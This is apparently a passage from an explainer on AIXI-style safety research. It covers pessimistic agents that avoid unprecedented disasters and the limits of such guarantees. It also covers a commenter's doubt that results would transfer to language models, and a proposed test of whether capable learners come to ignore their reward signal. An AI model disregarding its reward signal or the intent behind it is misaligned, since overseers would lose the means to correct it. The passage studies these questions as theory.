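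They also prove, under an assumption about which models the agent considers, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The agent's data can't rule out a model in which such an event ends all future reward, so it plans as if that might be true. The designers therefore don't have to list the disasters they fear. But pessimism only helps with possibilities the models include. In the version of the lever example where pressing the lever breaks something that neither program represents, the agent would ignore the breakage whatever the value of β.

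Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that an imitator would probably also match its mentor. They hope that a pessimistic agent would do much better than some mentors, but they prove this only in a toy case. Researchers have proved only one stronger performance guarantee for general environments, which is that an agent eventually acts as well as possible. Cohen and Hutter showed in another paper that this guarantee is incompatible with safety.

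A language model has no list of weighted world models, so engineers would need a substitute for the set M_β. Wyeth suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs, perhaps with a system that contains several expert models. AIXI Labs thinks its practical measures are likely to succeed only if alignment is easy and superintelligence doesn't arrive too soon.

The commenter who objected that AIXI ignores reward's role as a signal, and so solves a different problem from the one developers face, also questioned whether results about AIXI would carry over to the systems companies train. Theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but that doesn't show that those systems are approaching it. The commenter also pointed out that people know their senses can mislead them and still learn what others value, so it isn't clear why a machine would stop learning from its reward signal because it knew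 how the signal reached it.

One of the lab's members replied to another reader that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI. The comparison fits their training as predictors better than it fits their behavior after training with reward. As a more direct test, the commenter proposed building a series of systems, each better than the last at learning what people want, and seeing whether one eventually starts to ignore the signal as AIXI does.
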